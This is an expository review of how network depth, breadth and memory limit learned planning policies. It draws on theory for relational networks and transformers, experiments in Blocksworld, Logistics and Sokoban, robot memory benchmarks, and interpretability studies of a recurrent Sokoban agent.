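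A network with few layers can still produce a long plan, because the policy is applied again to the new state after each action. The two-layer networks produced plans of 134 to 184 actions for the 50-block problems. In Triangle Tireworld, the car is safe if it always moves to a place with a spare tyre that is next to another place with a spare. Choosing such a move takes the same few layers on a map of any size. Toyer and colleagues trained a network for this problem with only eight non-zero weights.

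### Working backwards from clear(B)

Before training a network, it would be useful to know how many layers the domain needs. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) approaches this by turning search algorithms into networks and counting the layers.

*What Planning Problems Can a Relational Neural Network Solve?* starts from backward search, which takes the goal, picks an action that would achieve it, and makes that action's preconditions the new goals. Because the set of goals can become very large, the paper studies a version called serialized goal regression search, which achieves the preconditions one at a time in a fixed order.

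Suppose that A is on B, C is on A, the gripper is empty and the goal is clear(B). The last action must be unstack(A,B), which needs on(A,B), clear(A) and handempty. Only clear(A) is false at the start, so the search makes it a subgoal. Achieving it takes unstack(C,A), whose preconditions all hold, so this is the first action of the plan. The gripper now holds C, so the next subgoal is handempty. The search must achieve it without making clear(A) false again, so it puts C on the table rather than back on A. The gripper can then lift A off B.

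The search must clear A before it empties the gripper, because in the reverse order the gripper would be full again when it was time to lift A.

*Regression width* is the largest number of facts the search has to protect while it works on the next one. Here it is 1, because the search protects clear(A) while emptying the gripper. It doesn't have to protect on(A,B), since no shortest way of clearing A moves A. The definition also requires the rules to be optimally serializable, which means that any shortest plan for the first few preconditions must extend to a shortest plan that also achieves the next one. If a problem has N atoms and regression width k, the search takes time of order N^(k+1), apart from some polynomial factors. The problem's planning width, the number of atoms a forward search must track jointly, is at most k + 1.

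Mao and colleagues prove three theorems about turning these searches into relational networks. In the table, T is the length of a shortest plan and β is the largest number of objects in any atom. Breadth is the size of the largest group of objects with a joint vector, and corresponds to the number of variables in a logical formula.

| What the network computes | Depth that is enough | Breadth that is enough |
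|---|---|---|
| Plain backward search | proportional to T | β times the largest number of atoms in a goal set |
| Serialized search with width k | proportional to T | (k + 1)β |
| Serialized search with a rule selector | proportional to d times the selector's depth | β or the selector's breadth, whichever is larger |

The first network stores goal sets. Layer 1 contains the sets from which one action reaches the goal, layer 2 the sets from which two actions do, and so on. The second network needs less breadth because it tracks at most k + 1 atoms together. In Blocksworld, β is 2 and k is 1, so a breadth of 4 is enough for towers of any height.

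Both networks need about as many layers as the plan has actions, which may be exponentially many. The third network avoids this in some domains by using a *rule selector*, a formula that picks the right action, objects and order of preconditions directly from the state. For clear(B), the selector finds the block on top of B and chooses to unstack it. The network then follows a single line of subgoals instead of comparing alternatives, and d is the number of levels of subgoals. If each rule leads to several subgoals that need further work, d can be as small as the logarithm of T. For clear(B), each block leads to only one such subgoal, clearing the block above it, so d still grows with the height of the tower. A person has to write the selector or a network has to learn it, and some domains may not have a simple one.

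### Six domains

Mao and colleagues used this analysis to classify six standard domains, for goals with a single atom.

| Domain | Regression width | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 1 | constant | grows |
| Logistics | 0 | constant | grows |
| Gripper | 0 | constant | constant |
| Rovers | 0 | constant | grows |
| Elevator | 0 | constant | grows |
| Sokoban | not serializable | grows | grows |

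Logistics has width 0 because driving a truck does not unload the package inside it, so the search has no conditions to maintain. Gripper has constant depth because the robot can go from any room to any other in one move. A constant breadth may still be more than 2. Rovers, for example, has atoms with three objects, so its breadth is at least 3 by the theorem, which is consistent with the third variable that its value function needs.

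Sokoban differs from the others because several boxes may block the way to a square. The right order for moving them depends on the whole layout, since a box the agent pushes aside may end up where the next one has to go. No simple rule gives the order, and the number of positions the search must track can grow with the number of boxes.

The classification covers one goal at a time. With several goals, achieving them one after another still works in Logistics, Gripper, Rovers and Elevator, but the plans may not be the shortest.

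### Three experiments with depth

To test these predictions, Mao and colleagues trained Neural Logic Machines of breadth 2, a kind of relational network, on small instances with about 10 objects.

The first task, Assembly3, should need only a fixed number of layers. The agent must select an object of type A, then a B that matches the A, then a C that matches the B. Only one combination works, so before choosing the first object, the network has to check for a matching B that itself has a matching C. This takes two steps however many objects there are.

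The second task is a version of Logistics with trucks, cities and mostly one-way roads, so a truck often can't undo a wrong turn. The third is to clear a given block in Blocksworld. For these two tasks, one network had three layers, and the other's depth grew with the number of objects n. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over three training runs, and the average plan length for Blocksworld.

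| Task | Layers | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly3 | 1 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Assembly3 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Logistics | n/5 + 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 3 | 100% (2.9 actions) | 100% (10.2) | 100% (15.7) |
| Blocksworld | n/10 + 3 | 100% (2.5 actions) | 100% (3.1) | 100% (3.5) |

In Logistics, both networks have three layers at n = 10 and both are perfect. At n = 50, the second has eleven layers and is still perfect. It gets the extra layers by applying the same layer more often. The two networks therefore also differ in how they share weights, so the comparison does not fully isolate depth. But the first network's drop is what we would expect from the road example.

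The Blocksworld result shows that the number of layers needed depends on whether success means reaching the goal or reaching it in few moves. An agent that keeps moving clear blocks to the table will eventually uncover the target block. With three layers, the network cannot always identify which tower contains the target, so it takes apart unrelated towers. With 50 blocks, its plans were more than four times as long as those of the deeper network.

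Mao and colleagues chose the formulas n/5 + 1 and n/10 + 3 by hand. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) points out the same weakness in PLOI, a system that uses a GNN to select the objects a planner should consider. PLOI's designers set the number of layers separately for each domain, which limits how large a problem it could be expected to work on.

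### Upper bounds, lower bounds and Sokoban

The three theorems are upper bounds. They show that a network of a certain size is enough, but not that a smaller one must fail. The word "grows" in the table of six domains is therefore not proof that a larger network is necessary.

There is also a lower bound on the number of layers needed to find a route. In *On the Expressiveness and Generalization of Hypergraph Neural Networks*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2023) prove that a Neural Logic Machine with breadth 2 needs a number of layers proportional to k to decide whether a path of length k joins two marked nodes. Their proof uses two separate chains, much like the two roads. If the marks are on two of the four ends, a network with k − 1 layers cannot tell whether they are on the same chain. This supports the explanation for the Logistics failures, since those networks had breadth 2.

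With breadth 3, however, about log k layers are enough. Such a network can join two short paths at a shared node to get one twice as long, so the length of path it can find doubles with each round. A path of 1,000 steps takes about ten doublings. More breadth can therefore greatly reduce the depth needed, but it uses more memory. Luo and colleagues also note that many other graph problems, including finding shortest distances, have no known lower bound on depth.

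The number of layers also depends on how the state is described. If the input to a Blocksworld network includes the predicate above(x,y), the network can find the block to lift in a constant number of layers by selecting a clear block that is above B. Mao and colleagues call this a shortcut. It has the same drawbacks as the derived atoms for Logistics.

The known limits on constant-depth networks in general mostly rest on conjectures. *On the Computational Capability of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, unless TC0 equals NC1, a GNN with a constant number of layers cannot decide whether a graph is connected, even if its vector length grows in proportion to the number of nodes. NC1 contains the functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute with two-input gates, and most researchers expect it to be larger than TC0. *What graph neural networks cannot learn* (Loukas, 2019)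 proves that message-passing networks cannot solve several graph problems unless depth times vector length exceeds a polynomial in the graph's size.

None of these results settles whether a policy of fixed size can solve Sokoban in general. Mao and colleagues conjecture that it "likely cannot be solved" this way. Their analysis shows that serialized regression does not give a network of constant breadth, but a different construction might. They also cite Culberson's proof that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which Toyer and colleagues take as a reason to doubt that any polynomial-time general policy exists. That is plausible, but PSPACE-completeness concerns whether a puzzle has a solution, and a policy doesn't have to answer this in one pass. In principle, it could spread the work over exponentially many moves, using the positions of the boxes as memory. The proof for the 3SAT family avoids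 this problem because every plan in that family is short.

ASNets' failure on Sokoban is not much evidence either. Toyer and colleagues limited training to two hours, which made it difficult to use more than 10 to 20 instances. They point out that Groshev and colleagues trained their Sokoban network on 45,000.

### Transformers reach further but may not learn to

In a Transformer, every position in the input can read from every other, so information doesn't have to travel from neighbour to neighbour. The network still has to join single roads into routes, but it can do this by repeatedly doubling their length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a Transformer can decide connectivity if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Under standard conjectures, no fixed depth is enough for all graphs. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning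 in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a related limit without conjectures, but only for idealized attention that reads from the highest-scoring positions.

Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to decide connectivity on graphs with up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers are enough for up to about 2.1 billion nodes. The theoretical limit on connectivity therefore has little practical importance for a large Transformer.

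A network with enough layers to represent a solution may still fail to learn it. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified Transformer with L layers can handle paths of up to 3^L steps, which is 9 steps for two layers. If the weights are not negative, 3^L is also the maximum. They also trained ordinary two-layer Transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes, and the networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, the networks got almost none completely right, although the longest path has only 9 steps.

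Ye and colleagues trace the failure to training graphs that were too hard. If many of them contain paths longer than the network can follow, training rewards a crude rule that predicts two nodes are connected if both have many neighbours. When they removed the graphs with overlong paths, the networks learned the correct method. So harder training problems can make a policy worse if its network is too shallow for them.

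In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a task almost the same as the robot's choice at the junction. Several paths of equal length lead away from a starting node, and the network must name the first node on the path to the target without writing out intermediate steps. They trained each network on paths of a single length, with only the correct first node as feedback. A small eight-layer Transformer learned to look three steps ahead. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, two much larger language models, managed five. GPT-5.4, tested with examples in the prompt and written reasoning switched off, managed seven. These figures are generous, since a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of paths.

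Extra layers had fixed the failures of ASNets and of Mao and colleagues' networks, but they did not help the small Transformer here. The large models could also represent more than they had learned. When Xu and colleagues trained them directly on paths that needed six, seven or eight steps, the models never did better than guessing, but models trained on five steps could solve some problems with up to eight. Xu and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, who trained small Transformers on a mixture of short and long paths. Those networks learned to look at least 15 steps ahead, apparently because they could learn the method on short paths and then extend it.

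## Memory and state tracking when the full state is not visible

The policies discussed so far mostly received the full state as input, even if their networks could not use all of it. A robot with a camera receives only an *observation*, which can be the same in two different states. Such states are *aliased*. A *memoryless* policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, so it has to treat aliased states alike. The GNNs that confused two delivery states had a similar problem, and a different architecture helped there, but no architecture can distinguish aliased states from a single observation.

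### Two cells that look the same

Suppose a corridor has five cells in a row: the left end, A, the goal, B and the right end. A robot starts at one of the two ends. It recognizes each end by its wall, but A and B look identical. To reach the goal, it has to go right from A and left from B.

A deterministic memoryless policy must choose the same direction in both cells. If it chooses right, the robot reaches the goal in two moves from the left end, but from the right end it moves back and forth between that end and B forever.

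A policy that flips a fair coin in A and B avoids the loop. Let E be the expected number of moves from A. After one move, the robot is either at the goal or back at the left end, which is one move from A. So E = 1 + ½(1 + E), which gives E = 3, and the robot needs 4 moves on average from either end, twice the minimum. A biased coin is worse overall. If the robot goes right with probability 0.9, it needs about 2.2 moves on average from the left end but 20 from the right.

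The coin-flipping robot wastes more moves in a longer corridor. If each end is n moves from the goal and all the cells in between look alike, the robot wanders at random and needs n² moves on average to get from an end to the goal. For n = 10, that is 100 moves instead of 10.

The robot can solve the problem with one bit of memory that records which end it saw last. It keeps walking away from that end, which takes n moves from either side.

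### How much hidden state can cost

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) that an agent can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward by confusing just two states. Their example has two actions and two states that produce the same observation. Each state has a different correct action. The correct action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one loses R and leaves the agent where it is.

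The table gives the total payoff for R = 1, if each step reduces the weight of later payoffs by 10 percent.

| Policy | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Best policy that sees the state | 10 |
| Alternating between the two actions | at least 8 |
| Choosing at random | 0 on average |
| Best deterministic memoryless policy | at most −8 |

An agent that alternates actions can only choose wrongly on the first step, because a wrong action leaves it in a state where the other action is right. But the agent has to remember its last action. All the gaps are proportional to R.

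An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so standard algorithms search for one and would miss the better random policy in this example. Hidden state can also distort the values an algorithm learns. Singh and colleagues describe two observations that both lead to the same third observation with no immediate payoff, but only one of the first two reliably leads to a payoff of 2 a step later. TD(0), a standard method for learning values, still gives those two the same value because it bases each observation's value on the value of the next.

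Littman proved in the same year that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. "Best" also needs a definition, because a change to the policy can help from one starting point and hurt from another, as the biased coin does. Singh and colleagues recommend using the average reward per step. These results describe the worst case, though, and memoryless policies do fairly well in many tasks with hidden state.

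### Planning with beliefs

LAMA assumes that it knows the initial state, but other planners can handle uncertainty by keeping track of every state the agent might be in. A *belief state* gives each possible state a probability. After an action a and an observation o, the planner updates the belief b to b′ with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum uses the model to predict where the action leads. Multiplying by P(o | s′) then gives more weight to the states that fit the new observation, and the planner rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

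Suppose the corridor robot is switched on in A or B and doesn't know which. Its belief assigns probability ½ to each. The planner computes that moving right leads either to the goal or to the right end. The robot would recognize the right end and know that two moves to the left reach the goal. This plan takes (1 + 3)/2 = 2 moves on average, compared with 3 for the coin-flipping policy.

Because the agent always knows its own belief, a policy from beliefs to actions can be as good as any policy that remembers the whole history. But the number of possible beliefs grows quickly. Even if the planner ignores probabilities and only records which states are possible, 20 states give more than a million combinations. With probabilities, the beliefs form a continuum. The planner also needs a correct model of the sensors as well as the actions. Williams and Singh (1998), in *Experimental Results on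 Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, describe belief-based methods as notoriously demanding to compute and propose stochastic memoryless policies as an alternative. The corridor robot needs only a single bit of memory because only one fact about the past affects its next move.

### Working out the state from past actions

If the initial state is known and actions are deterministic, as in STRIPS, the past actions determine the current state. An ordinary program updates the state by adding and deleting a few atoms after each action. A transformer that receives only the initial state and the list of past actions has to compute the current state from the whole input, with the same number of layers for ten actions as for a thousand. Language models that write a plan one action at a time also have to do this.

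No training set contains every length, so the network needs *length generalization*, the ability to be right on longer lists after training on short ones. Researchers use a small programming language called C-RASP to predict when length generalization will happen. Each line of a C-RASP program computes a number or a yes/no answer at every position in the input. A line can check which token is at a position, count the earlier positions where some condition holds, add, subtract or compare counts, and combine answers with "and" and "not". Counting suits transformers because an attention layer that weights all earlier tokens equally computes the fraction of them that have a given property.

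A variant called C-RASP[Pos] can also look back a fixed number of positions. Neither version has loops or an instruction for finding the most recent token of a given kind. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under a formal model of training, a transformer can learn any task that has a C-RASP[Pos] program from short inputs and generalize to longer ones. In experiments, transformers tend to fail on longer inputs if the task has no such program.

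### Checking a plan by counting

*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to planning. The network reads an initial state, a plan and a goal, and decides whether every action is legal and the plan reaches the goal. This requires tracking which atoms are true at each step.

In a *delete-free* domain, actions only add atoms. An atom is then true if it was true at the start or if an earlier action added it. For example, if unstack and the other actions deleted nothing, holding(c) would stay true for the rest of the plan after unstack(c,b).

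In a *well-formed* domain, such as Blocksworld, actions can delete atoms too, but no legal action adds an atom that is already true or deletes one that is already false. Each atom's additions and deletions therefore alternate, so a program can compute its current value by adding the number of additions to its initial value and subtracting the number of deletions. For example, handempty starts out true, putdown and stack add it, and pickup and unstack delete it. After unstack(c,b), putdown(c) and unstack(b,a), its value is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the gripper is full and unstack(a,x) would be illegal. The program does the same for every atom and counts the violated preconditions. Its values may be wrong after an illegal action, but by then the plan has already failed.

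If the objects are always the same, the program can have separate lines for every atom. This doesn't work when longer plans include new objects, so Sarrof and colleagues extended the language to C\*-RASP. A C\*-RASP program can check whether the same object name appears in two places, whatever the name is. To check the precondition at(b,r) of pick(b,r,g), it looks for an earlier mention of the same ball and the same room in the right positions. Sarrof and colleagues prove that every delete-free or well-formed domain has a C\*-RASP program that checks plans. A transformer should therefore be able to generalize to longer plans and more objects at the same time.

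### Where counting is not enough

Ordinary STRIPS allows an action to add an atom that is already true. In a test domain called Colors, the agent can put a red ball in a bag that already contains red, which changes nothing. Compare two plans that start with an empty bag:

- add red, add red, remove red
- remove red, add red, add red

Both plans have two additions and one removal, but only the second leaves red in the bag. Whether red is in the bag depends on the last action that involved red. Any number of actions with other colours may follow that action, so looking back a fixed number of positions may not find it.

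In its simplest form, this is a formal language called FlipFlop. Action *a* switches a lamp off, *b* switches it on and *e* does nothing. If the lamp is initially off and must end up on, a plan is valid exactly when its last action other than *e* is *b*. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP[Pos] program recognizes FlipFlop, and Sarrof and colleagues extended this result to C\*-RASP.

Some transformers can express the solution to FlipFlop. Núñez-Molina and colleagues showed in 2025 that an idealized transformer, whose attention picks out single positions, can check STRIPS plans over a fixed set of atoms. So ordinary transformers have trouble with FlipFlop because they don't learn a method that works at every length.

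Conditional effects, which depend on the state in which the agent acts, create a different obstacle. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours. Suppose three lights in a row are all off at the start and must all be off at the end. Any string of *a*'s and *b*'s can be translated into a plan for this puzzle. Each *a* becomes a press of light 1 followed by a press of light 2. The first press toggles lights 1 and 2, and the second toggles all three, so only light 3 changes. Each *b* becomes two presses of light 1, which change nothing. The plan is valid exactly when the number of *a*'s is even.

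A network that can check Lights Out plans can therefore also solve PARITY, which AC0 circuits cannot solve. A C-RASP program can count the *a*'s, but it cannot test whether an arbitrarily large count is even.

### Results on longer plans

Sarrof and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Half of the plans were valid, so guessing would score 50 percent. They compared two versions of each domain. For Colors and Heavy Grippers (Gripper with heavy balls and a battery), they also varied plan length and the number of objects separately. The table shows accuracy at the upper end of each range.

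| Domain and version | Longest plans | Most objects |
|---|---|---|
| Colors, well-formed | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Colors, ordinary STRIPS | 63.5% | 66.6% |
| Heavy Grippers, well-formed | 98.1% | 100% |
| Heavy Grippers, delete-free | 90.1% | 96.2% |

The networks for both versions of Colors were almost perfect on plans of the training length. So the network for the STRIPS version had learned to check short plans, but its method did not generalize to longer ones.

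In Lights Out with conditional effects, accuracy stayed at chance even for short plans. The theorem only concerns generalization to longer plans, so it doesn't explain this result. Training must have failed for some other reason.

Another version of Lights Out has a separate action for every combination of lights that a press can affect. This makes the domain well-formed, and the network generalized perfectly despite the 512 action schemas. But the agent must now do work that the checker did before. Each action's name specifies which of the affected lights are on, so the agent must know this before it can choose a legal action.

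Well-formed domains are common. Sarrof and colleagues checked the ten domains in the learning track of the 2023 planning competition by hand and found that seven were well-formed. One of the exceptions is Satellite, where a satellite can take the same picture twice. The theorem implies that transformers will fail in some domains that are not well-formed, but not necessarily in all of them.

### From checking plans to choosing actions

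The result is about checking plans and doesn't transfer directly to policies that produce them. Finding a plan is usually harder than checking one, but a policy may have one advantage, because it produces the history it later reads. If it never adds a colour that is already in the bag, its history stays well-formed and counting is enough. The proofs also depend on valid plans with loops, which shortest plans never have.

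The formal model of training is also idealized. It selects the simplest network that is correct on *every* short input, whereas real training uses a sample of inputs and may not find the simplest solution. It covers transformers with learned position vectors or no position vectors, but not those with the rotary encodings common in current language models. It also assumes that the network answers without writing out intermediate steps. A network that wrote out the state after each action would have a much easier task.

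### Robots that see only the current image

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. *Rethinking Progression of Memory State in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) points out that many VLAs use only the current image and the instruction, so they are memoryless policies. According to *Non-Markovian Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Keyframe Chaining* (2026), this is often enough for short tasks, where the image shows everything that matters. It is not enough for tasks such as wiping a table exactly three times or putting a book back where it came from.

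*RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 16 simulated tasks in which the same image can require different actions. It also presents 14 variants of π0.5, a memoryless VLA from Physical Intelligence, with different kinds of memory. The table compares π0.5 with two of these variants on four of the tasks. One variant also receives evenly spaced past images. In the other, a separate model writes the next subgoal, with image coordinates, based on the current image and its earlier subgoals. For comparison, a further test used correct subgoals supplied by the simulator.

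| Task | Current image only | Past images | Written subgoals | Correct subgoals | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cube a given number of times | 43% | 87% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Find a cube after a video shows it being covered | 20% | 33% | 89% | 99% | 90% |
| Copy a movement from a video | 3% | 54% | 7% | 97% | 84% |
| Press a button when a cube passes for the nth time | 7% | 42% | 0% | 50% | 78% |
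| Average of all 16 tasks | 18% | 45% | 33% | 84% | 91% |

Giving the memoryless policy correct subgoals raises its average success rate from 18 to 84 percent. So most of its failures happen because it lacks information about what to do next, not because it can't carry out the movements. There are exceptions, such as inserting a peg, where it succeeds only 16 percent of the time even with correct subgoals. The human scores are not directly comparable, because people chose actions from a list and a perfect controller carried them out.

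The table also shows that different tasks require different kinds of memory. A written subgoal can record a count or a location, but it describes movement poorly. Giving π0.5 its own past actions raised the average only to 20 percent, which makes sense because those actions don't record what the camera saw. Recurrent memory, which compresses the past into a fixed-size summary, averaged about 22 percent at most. Dai and colleagues think unstable training caused this low result, so it is not good evidence against recurrence in general.

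Memory also helped on a real robot. Across four tasks with ten attempts each, π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 40 attempts, while a policy that used written subgoals as memory succeeded in 19 and one that used past images succeeded in 25.

### What changes when a robot can remember

*MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures in π0.6, a newer model from the same company. The model did no better than guessing when it had to remember which of four drawers contained an object (25 percent correct) or decide whether to add another scoop of coffee (50 percent correct).

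One learned robot policy uses two kinds of memory. A video encoder combines recent images, covering up to 54 seconds in the experiments, and a short text summarizes earlier events. The model rewrites this text as it works, for example by replacing descriptions of three bowls with "I placed three bowls in the top right cabinet". With this memory, the robot could clean a kitchen or fetch the ingredients for a recipe, tasks that required it to remember events for up to fifteen minutes. Both kinds of memory were necessary. Without the video, the robot sometimes washed the same plate indefinitely, and without the text it lost track of which steps it had completed.

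In one test, which resembles the corridor, the robot has to open a fridge, but it isn't clear which way the door opens. The door looks the same after a failed attempt, so a memoryless policy may repeat its mistake. Torne and colleagues trained policies with and without memory on the same human corrections, and the policy with memory was much better at switching to another approach.

Giving the model a list of all its past instructions worked much worse than giving it the summary. In the training demonstrations, "pick up bowl" usually appears once and succeeds. If a real robot fails three times and tries again, its list contains the same instruction four times in a row, which the model has rarely seen. Nearly every instruction in the demonstrations changes the state, but some instructions on the real robot do not, which is similar to the difference between the two versions of Colors. The summary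 avoids this problem because the model updates it only after the robot has picked up the bowl.

A longer input can also make a policy worse. In earlier studies, robots with access to their history sometimes learned to copy their previous actions instead of responding to the scene. Torne and colleagues did not see this decline. Their model matched π0.6 on difficult tasks that need no memory, which they attribute to varied training data. When they added the video memory only in the final stage of training, a model with the same architecture used it noticeably less well, so the difference came from training.

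More recent results on the *RoboMME* tasks are only slightly better. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports an average of 49 percent, compared with the earlier 45 percent. Its system combines a recurrent summary with past images selected for relevance to the task, so recurrence can be useful in the right design. On four tasks with a real robot, success rose from 37.5 to 62.5 percent, with the largest gains where the robot had to repeat an action and keep track of its progress. *HeLM* (2026) still describes tasks that require working memory as a key challenge for real-world robots. Its system also keeps notes in plain language and changes them only when something relevant to the task happens or the instruction changes.

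## Recurrence and written reasoning before each action

Memory can help an agent even when it sees the full state, because a network can carry an unfinished calculation from one move to the next. A language model can also write out its reasoning before it acts. Both kinds of agent still take in a state and output a single action, so it isn't obvious whether they are reactive.

### A planner inside a policy

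One program could run LAMA in every state and return only the first action of the plan, while another could look up the same actions in a huge table. These programs differ only in how much they compute before each action, as do the shortest-plan replanner and the decision tree. A network that imitated LAMA perfectly would be a third program that chooses the same actions.

A network that imitates a planner is harder to classify. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a definition of planning should exclude such a network if it emulates the planner almost perfectly. They preferred to judge an agent by its behaviour, expecting a planning agent to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think.

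In the example above, thinking time is the most useful of these tests. The table handles every situation, but extra time never changes its answers, whereas LAMA solves more problems when it can search for longer. A network might improve with time for reasons other than planning, so later researchers also looked at what happens inside the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. LAMA meets this definition even when it outputs one action at a time, but the two-rule policy for clear(x) does not, because it never represents any action beyond the next one.

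### A recurrent network for Sokoban

Guez and colleagues designed the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that keeps a grid of numbers in memory, with 32 numbers per layer for each square of the board. In each layer, small filters update every square from its neighbours, and a shortcut sends averages and maxima over the whole board to every square. DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, which gives nine layers of computation in sequence. The grid stays in memory after the move, so the next calculation starts where the last one ended.

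DRC(3,3) was trained by reinforcement learning on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid, without being given the rules or a search algorithm. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 percent of new levels from the same generator. A large network without recurrence solved 96 percent, and I2A, an agent that simulates future moves with a learned model, solved 84 percent. On levels with seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 percent of its performance, compared with 18.5 percent for a version with one layer that runs once per move.

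Separate layers can partly replace repetition. On harder levels, a DRC with nine different layers that ran once per move learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but ended up slightly better, at 94 percent against 91.5 percent. A single layer repeated nine times did worse than both. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) found that recurrent networks do best in Sokoban with two to four layers, while networks without recurrence keep improving with more. This fits the idea that a recurrent network can spread its calculation over several moves. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies with the same number of parameters can do much better if they use more computation.

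### Extra time before the first move

To test whether the DRC could benefit from more time, Guez and colleagues froze the game for up to ten steps at the start while the network kept running on the same image. The DRC then solved about 5 percent more levels of medium difficulty. A plain recurrent network without the grid structure did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and measured a gain of 4.7 percent from six thinking steps. Thinking for more than 16 steps made the results slightly worse. The extra time mainly prevented early mistakes. When the network had no extra time and failed a level it could otherwise solve, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which can permanently block the other boxes.

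The agent sometimes gives the network extra time on its own by walking in a circle without touching a box. Each step carries a small penalty, so training should discourage this unless it is useful. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six forced thinking steps removed about 75 percent of the circles near the start of a level. When they replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made the same moves it had originally made after the circle, for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. They also trained versions that could wait at a lower penalty than moving, and these agents often waited instead of walking in circles.

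The agent has therefore learned to vary how much it computes before an important move, even though the network does the same amount of computation at every time step. This works in Sokoban because the boxes stay where they are while the agent walks. It would be less useful in an environment that changes quickly.

### Reading the plan inside the network

Better performance with more time suggests planning, but it doesn't show what the network computes. Bush and colleagues used probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from a network's internal numbers, to look for plans. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square. Each probe had only 160 parameters and did far better than a similar probe that read the board directly.

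The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the arrows first follow a direct route that is blocked, then change to a longer one. The predictions also match the agent's later moves better the longer the network runs. The probes in the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues correctly predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance.

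A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's internal numbers. They added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. With this change in the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 percent of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent. With patterns from random probes, the rates were 27.8 and 4.1 percent, so the represented route does influence the agent's behaviour.

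It was less clear whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues used the word only for a process that generates several plans, evaluates them and picks the one with the highest value. They found no sign of such values in the network. The levels that needed more thinking were also not the ones where A* has to examine more states. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

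*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the network's weights, explains much of this evidence. It reports that 59 of the 96 numbers stored for each square represent routes. A high value in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right. The filters copy this value to the next square on the right, which extends the route by one step. Other filters extend routes backward from the targets. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

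So the network represents alternatives at the same time and drops those that fail, but it doesn't calculate a separate value for each complete plan. It tends to choose shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner. The filters also contain part of a transition model, since they encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing it from the other 37 channels reduced the rate by 10.5 percent. They found the same mechanisms in four more networks they trained independently.

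The original network accepts only 10 × 10 boards, but the 2024 study replaced its last layers with probes so that it could run on larger ones. It then solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16 on, however long it ran. LAMA's search is complete and has no such limit. The network's failure probably came from its learned weights rather than its architecture, because in the 2025 study it solved a 40 × 40 level once its route-extending filters were made 1.4 times as strong. Training on small boards had not produced weights that could handle longer routes. The filters are also specific to pushing boxes around a grid, so the network is a domain-specific planner.

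### Chess without search

The DRC can keep working on a plan from one move to the next, whereas a transformer without memory has to start again in every position and can't revise its output after its last layer. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used chess to test how much search such a network can replace.

Researchers took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Producing these 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. The researchers trained transformers to predict the estimates, the largest with 270 million parameters and 16 layers. In a game, the model evaluates every legal move and plays the one it rates highest. The search is *amortized*, meaning that its computation is done once, before training,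 and spread over all the games played afterwards.

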